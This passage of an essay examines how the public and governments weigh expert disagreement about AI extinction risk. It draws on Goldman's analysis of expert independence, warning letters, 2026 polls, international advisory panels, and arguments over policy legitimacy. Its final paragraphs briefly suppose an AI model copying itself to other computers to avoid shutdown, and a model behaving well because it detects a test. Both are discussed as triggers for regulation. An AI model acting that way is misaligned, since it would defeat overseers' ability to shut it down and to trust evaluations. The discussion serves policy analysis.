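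The three men's records on what AI can do are mixed. All of them were right about neural networks when most of their colleagues were not interested. But Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do the job better within five years. Hospitals still need radiologists. LeCun said in January 2022 that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were correctly answering questions about such situations.

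In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably predict later ones well. Such a record is therefore still useful for judging who is right about how fast AI will advance. It is much less useful for judging who is right about whether advanced AI would kill people, since the three could agree on every milestone and still disagree about that.

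### When agreement counts

The remaining sign is the number of experts who agree, which campaigners use most. Goldman objects that extra believers may add no evidence. He imagines a guru whose followers believe everything the guru believes. If the guru is right nine times out of ten, so is each follower, but someone who has already heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing a thousand followers agree.

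He proves this with the ratio that has served throughout to weigh evidence. Suppose expert X believes a claim, such as that the risk of extinction by AI is at least 10%, and expert Y believes it too. The evidence from both together is

If X and Y both believe a claim, the strength of the evidence their agreement provides is [P(X believes it | true) ÷ P(X believes it | false)] × [P(Y believes it | true, and X believes it) ÷ P(Y believes it | false, and X believes it)]. The second ratio measures how much Y's belief adds once X's is known.

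If Y always follows X, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so Y's agreement changes nothing. It also changes nothing if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether X is right or wrong, because the bracket still equals 1. Y adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

Suppose ten experts all accept a claim, and each, judging alone, would accept it 60% of the time if it were true and 30% of the time if it were false.

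| How the other nine formed their view | Evidence from all ten |
|---|---|
| Each judged independently | 1,024 to 1 |
| They agree with the first expert 90% of the time if he is right and 85% if he is wrong | 3.3 to 1 |
| They always follow the first expert | 2 to 1 |

The middle row assumes that the nine don't also influence one another. This row is probably the most realistic for people who have read the same few books, and in it ten experts count for less than two independent ones. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a layperson may assume experts are independent until she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people who work in one field very often take ideas from the same colleagues. He added that a smaller group can outweigh a larger one if its members are more reliable and more independent, so nobody would have to believe creationists just because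 they outnumbered evolutionary biologists.

Goldman allows for two kinds of independence between experts. The second expert may have separate evidence, as a second eyewitness does, or may examine the first expert's reasons and accept them only after failing to find flaws. There is hardly any separate evidence about extinction, so independent agreement about it must mostly be of the second kind. This makes a change of mind more informative than lifelong conviction. Hinton spent decades developing neural networks without much fear of them. He began to worry in 2023, when he came to think that digital systems might learn better than brains do, partly because many copies can share what each has learned. His agreement is stronger evidence than that of a student who entered the field because she was already afraid. But LeCun's disagreement is also evidence, since he once worked in Hinton's laboratory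 and rejects the same reasons knowing them well.

### Warnings by signature

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the best-known appeal to expert agreement, a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

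The statement gave no probability, mechanism or policy, so people who disagreed about all three could sign it. Someone who thinks a 1% risk is high and someone who expects the risk to kill them could both sign. Narayanan and Kapoor strongly disagree with the statement, but they call it "admirably blunt" because it didn't present a fear as a measurement. The statement showed politicians that insiders shared the fear, but readers couldn't tell much from the number of signatures about how many signatories had come to that fear independently.

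In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, mostly OpenAI, published a letter that drew its authority from their inside knowledge. They argued that companies have information about the risks of their systems that they have little obligation to share, and asked for the right to warn the public without retaliation. In 2026 laboratory employees signed another letter, and Hinton briefed Congress. An employee can tell legislators about tests and failures that outsiders haven't seen, while Hinton can explain why neural networks may learn goals their makers didn't intend. The employee's evidence is easier to check, because a committee can ask the company for its records.

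That September several current and former Anthropic employees warned that AI could kill everyone, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in favour of slowing development, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). President Trump has called such warnings a "hoax". The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports that he then met technology leaders at the White House and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves. A person can consistently doubt the companies' warnings and trust their promises, but would need to explain why, since both come from people with the same interests.

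### The dissenters

LeCun makes two separate arguments against the warnings. The first is that language models don't understand the physical world well enough to lead to human-level intelligence. The second is that a more intelligent system would have no wish to dominate unless someone gave it one, and that engineers would make such systems safe gradually, as they did with jet engines. Evidence that language models have advanced faster than he expected would not answer the second argument. Critics usually answer it by saying that engineers made aircraft safe by studying crashes, and that people might not survive the first serious failure of a superintelligent system. LeCun doesn't expect a system to become that powerful so suddenly, so he and his critics disagree largely about speed.

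The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doesn't fit into either camp. He has argued for years that language models are unreliable and that making them bigger won't produce general intelligence. His article "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" came out in March 2022, a year before GPT-4, and looks like a poor forecast. His warning that the models would go on inventing facts has held up much better. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and he told a Senate committee that new AI products should pass a safety review, as medicines do. His reason was that an unreliable system that millions of people depend on can do great harm even if it is nowhere near superintelligent.

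A journalist who contrasts a worried scientist with an unworried one would leave out Marcus, who fits neither description. She would also miss that people can agree on a safety review while disagreeing completely about extinction.

### What Americans believe

Three polls in September and October 2026 asked Americans about extinction or the destruction of humanity. How many people count as worried depends on the question.

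| Answer | Poll | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac | 73% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | Politico | 63% |
| A significant risk, or almost certain | Politico | 37% |
| A high risk of human extinction | ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos | 33% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | Politico | 17% |

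The figures come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), The Blaze and The Pulse of NH. Newspapers can easily misreport such figures. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) says that about two-thirds of Politico's respondents warned of "moderate risk", but only 26% chose that answer. The two-thirds also includes everyone who chose something worse.

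These answers are not probabilities, and the last row should not be read literally. If one American in six expected the destruction of humanity, it would probably show in how people save and plan. The public's answers also depend heavily on the format, as the 2022 survey showed. But the polls do show that people rank extinction below more familiar dangers. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems and 65% a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) reports that about half of adults expect AI to worsen people's ability to think creatively and to form meaningful relationships.

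The public doesn't always adopt experts' views. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compared 5,410 adults with 1,013 people who had written for or spoken at AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Fewer experts expected AI to reduce the number of jobs overall (39%, compared with 64% of the public), but more expected it to reduce the number of jobs for truck drivers (62%, compared with 33%).

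These results also depend on who counts as an expert. Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected a positive effect. Sixty percent of those at universities had little or no confidence that companies would use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those in private business. McClain and colleagues say that their expert figures represent only the people who responded, so experts drawn from a different list of conferences might have been less optimistic.

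### Whom Americans trust

The people who warn about AI are not especially popular. Dror Walter and three colleagues compared public views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (2025). People viewed AI scientists most negatively, mainly because they thought AI research was causing unintended consequences. Walter says in the Annenberg Public Policy Center's account of the study that this unease calls for open, continuing assessment of how well regulation is working. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

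So most Americans don't trust these leaders but share a fear that several of them have expressed. They may have got the fear from films, from scientists or from their own use of AI. Or they may believe an executive they distrust when he says his product is dangerous, as they might believe a tobacco company that admitted cigarettes were harmful. The polls can't separate these explanations. The warnings of September 2026 may have had only a limited effect. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, the share of people who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives had barely changed since March.

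Experiments are better evidence of how warnings affect people's concerns. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2025 on three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Participants who read headlines about catastrophic risks from AI became more concerned about such risks, but no less concerned about present harms such as bias and false information, which still worried them more. The experiments measured what people said shortly after reading, so they can't show how long the effect lasts.

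People also decide who is an expert partly by what the expert concludes. In 2011 Dan Kahan and colleagues showed Americans descriptions of invented scientists with excellent credentials who took one side or the other on climate change, nuclear waste or gun laws. Participants were much more likely to call a scientist an expert if his conclusion suited their political outlook. Political outlook may matter less for AI at present. Walter and colleagues found that political ideology predicted views of AI science much less well than views of climate science. A survey of 2,519 adults by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) also found that AI was not a polarized issue, though trust in scientists to keep the public's interests in mind differed by party.

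The evidence is mixed on whether views about extinction divide along party lines. In the Politico poll, 17% on both the left and the right thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. If party leaders take sides, people may begin to choose their AI experts by party, as they do on climate change.

### Experts whom governments appoint

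Governments can also ask a committee to weigh experts' views. After a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the British government asked Bengio to chair what became the International AI Safety Report. About 30 countries, the European Union, the United Nations and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) nominated an advisory panel, while independent specialists wrote the text and had the final say over it. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second, by more than 100 experts, in February 2026.

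The report describes disagreement cautiously. Its first edition said that some experts consider a loss of control over AI implausible, some consider it likely, and others see a modest chance that deserves attention because the harm would be so severe. This honestly answers one of Goldman's secondary questions, but it doesn't tell a minister how many experts hold each view or whether they reached it independently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change has measurements and tested models to justify defining "likely" as a probability of at least 66%, but a similar scale for AI might only make guesses look official.

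Bengio's leadership of the committee is a problem because he is one of the best-known people on one side of the argument. A committee led by LeCun would have the same problem. Governments partly made up for this by nominating advisers, but advisers who are independent of Bengio may not be independent of the governments that nominated them, or of the books that everyone in the field has read.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. Like the members of the UN's panel on nuclear war, they serve in a personal capacity. No more than two may come from the same country, which partly addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint that the field represents few people's values. The Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over the objections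 of the United States, where many of the leading AI laboratories are based.

The UN panel covers only non-military uses of AI, and its reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. If its reports and Bengio's draw on the same papers and people, their agreement will be little stronger as evidence than one report alone, though ministers may be tempted to treat them as independent sources.

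### May a state act on a number it can't justify?

Besides questioning the quality of the estimates, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike someone betting on a horse, an official who restricts people has to justify the decision to them, so the forecaster has to be able to justify the estimate to the official. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. Small companies and researchers who depend on such models would bear most of the burden, and officials couldn't justify that to them by citing the median from a survey.

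Narayanan and Kapoor describe how putting a number on a vague fear can give it authority. Experts turn the fear into a figure such as 10%, and officials who aren't used to probabilities turn the figure back into a vague fear that now seems to be based on research. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore say that policymakers should ignore surveys that present researchers' combined estimates without the reasoning behind them.

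Defenders of forecasting reply that a government still has to judge the risk even if it leaves out the numbers. An official who calls the risk "negligible" has estimated it too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, which is a forecast about the same unprecedented event. A reader commented under their essay that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would raise it.

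Simple arithmetic confirms the reply. American agencies value the prevention of one death at roughly $10 million, so the lives of 340 million Americans come to about $3,400 trillion. A policy that would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction by AI is therefore worth its cost if the original risk is greater than the cost divided by $340 trillion. The table uses the tournament's median estimates for 2100 and counts only Americans alive today.

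| Cost of the policy | Worth it if the risk is above | At the superforecasters' 0.38% | At the AI specialists' 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $34 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| $3.4 trillion | 1% | No | Yes |
| $34 trillion | 10% | No | No |

The defenders of forecasting are right that a government that rejects the first policy because of its cost is acting as if the risk were below 1 in 10,000, whether or not anyone says so. But the calculation also depends on the "tenth", which nobody can justify either. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restrictions would add to the risk, a higher estimate of the risk makes the policy look worse. An official may therefore need to know more about whether a policy would work than about the exact probability of extinction.

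This reply doesn't refute the legitimacy argument, which is about what the state owes to the people it restricts. But the argument leaves out what permitting AI imposes on people. If AI might kill people who never agreed to its development, permitting it also relies on a controversial belief, that the risk is low enough. Reasonable people can reject that belief too, and they would bear the harm. Kent made the same point about colliders. Democracies also don't always put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions. A drug company, for example, has to show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it.

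The comparison with medicines is limited because a drug company can run a trial and pass it, while no trial could show that a future AI system has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. A law that demanded such proof would amount to a ban, and the people who lost out could fairly ask for better grounds than a disputed estimate. A government has a stronger case when it asks a developer for evidence the developer could produce, such as proof that outsiders can't steal a model or that staff can shut it down.

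### Policies that don't depend on one estimate

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that are compatible with a range of estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Several policies fit this description, such as laws that require companies to report serious incidents, protect their models from theft, let outsiders test them and leave employees free to speak. After the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, people who regard AI as faulty software have reason to want incident reports, and so do people who think those agents were an early sign of something worse. Marcus's safety review could also appeal to both groups.

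Such measures are also popular. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. People agree less about stronger measures. In the same poll, 30% wanted to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) likewise found that Americans wanted development slowed but not stopped, though 48% of Politico's respondents favoured a pause. Popularity makes it easier to justify a policy's burdens to the people who bear them, but it doesn't show that the policy would work.

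The reader who commented on the essay asked whether policies should also be good enough if the risk is high. The recommendation's main weakness is that it doesn't require this. Incident reports are worth having at any level of risk, but they are plainly inadequate if the chance of extinction is 10%. A government that adopts only the policies it would want if the risk were negligible is acting on an estimate that the risk is negligible.

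A government could instead decide in advance how it will respond to certain events. The law might require a company to stop training a model if outside testers find that it can copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. Sceptics might accept this because they think the finding is very unlikely and so expect the rule to impose little burden. Worried specialists would get a strong measure in the case they fear. The two groups need not agree on how likely that case is.

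They would still have to agree on what counts as avoiding shutdown before anyone stands to gain or lose money from the answer. The rule also fails if the dangerous ability appears without warning, or if a model behaves well because it detects the test. Someone also has to announce that the sign has appeared. If the law leaves that to the company, it relies on leaders whom three-quarters of Americans distrust. An outside body will need access to unreleased models and staff who understand them, many of whom will have worked for the companies.
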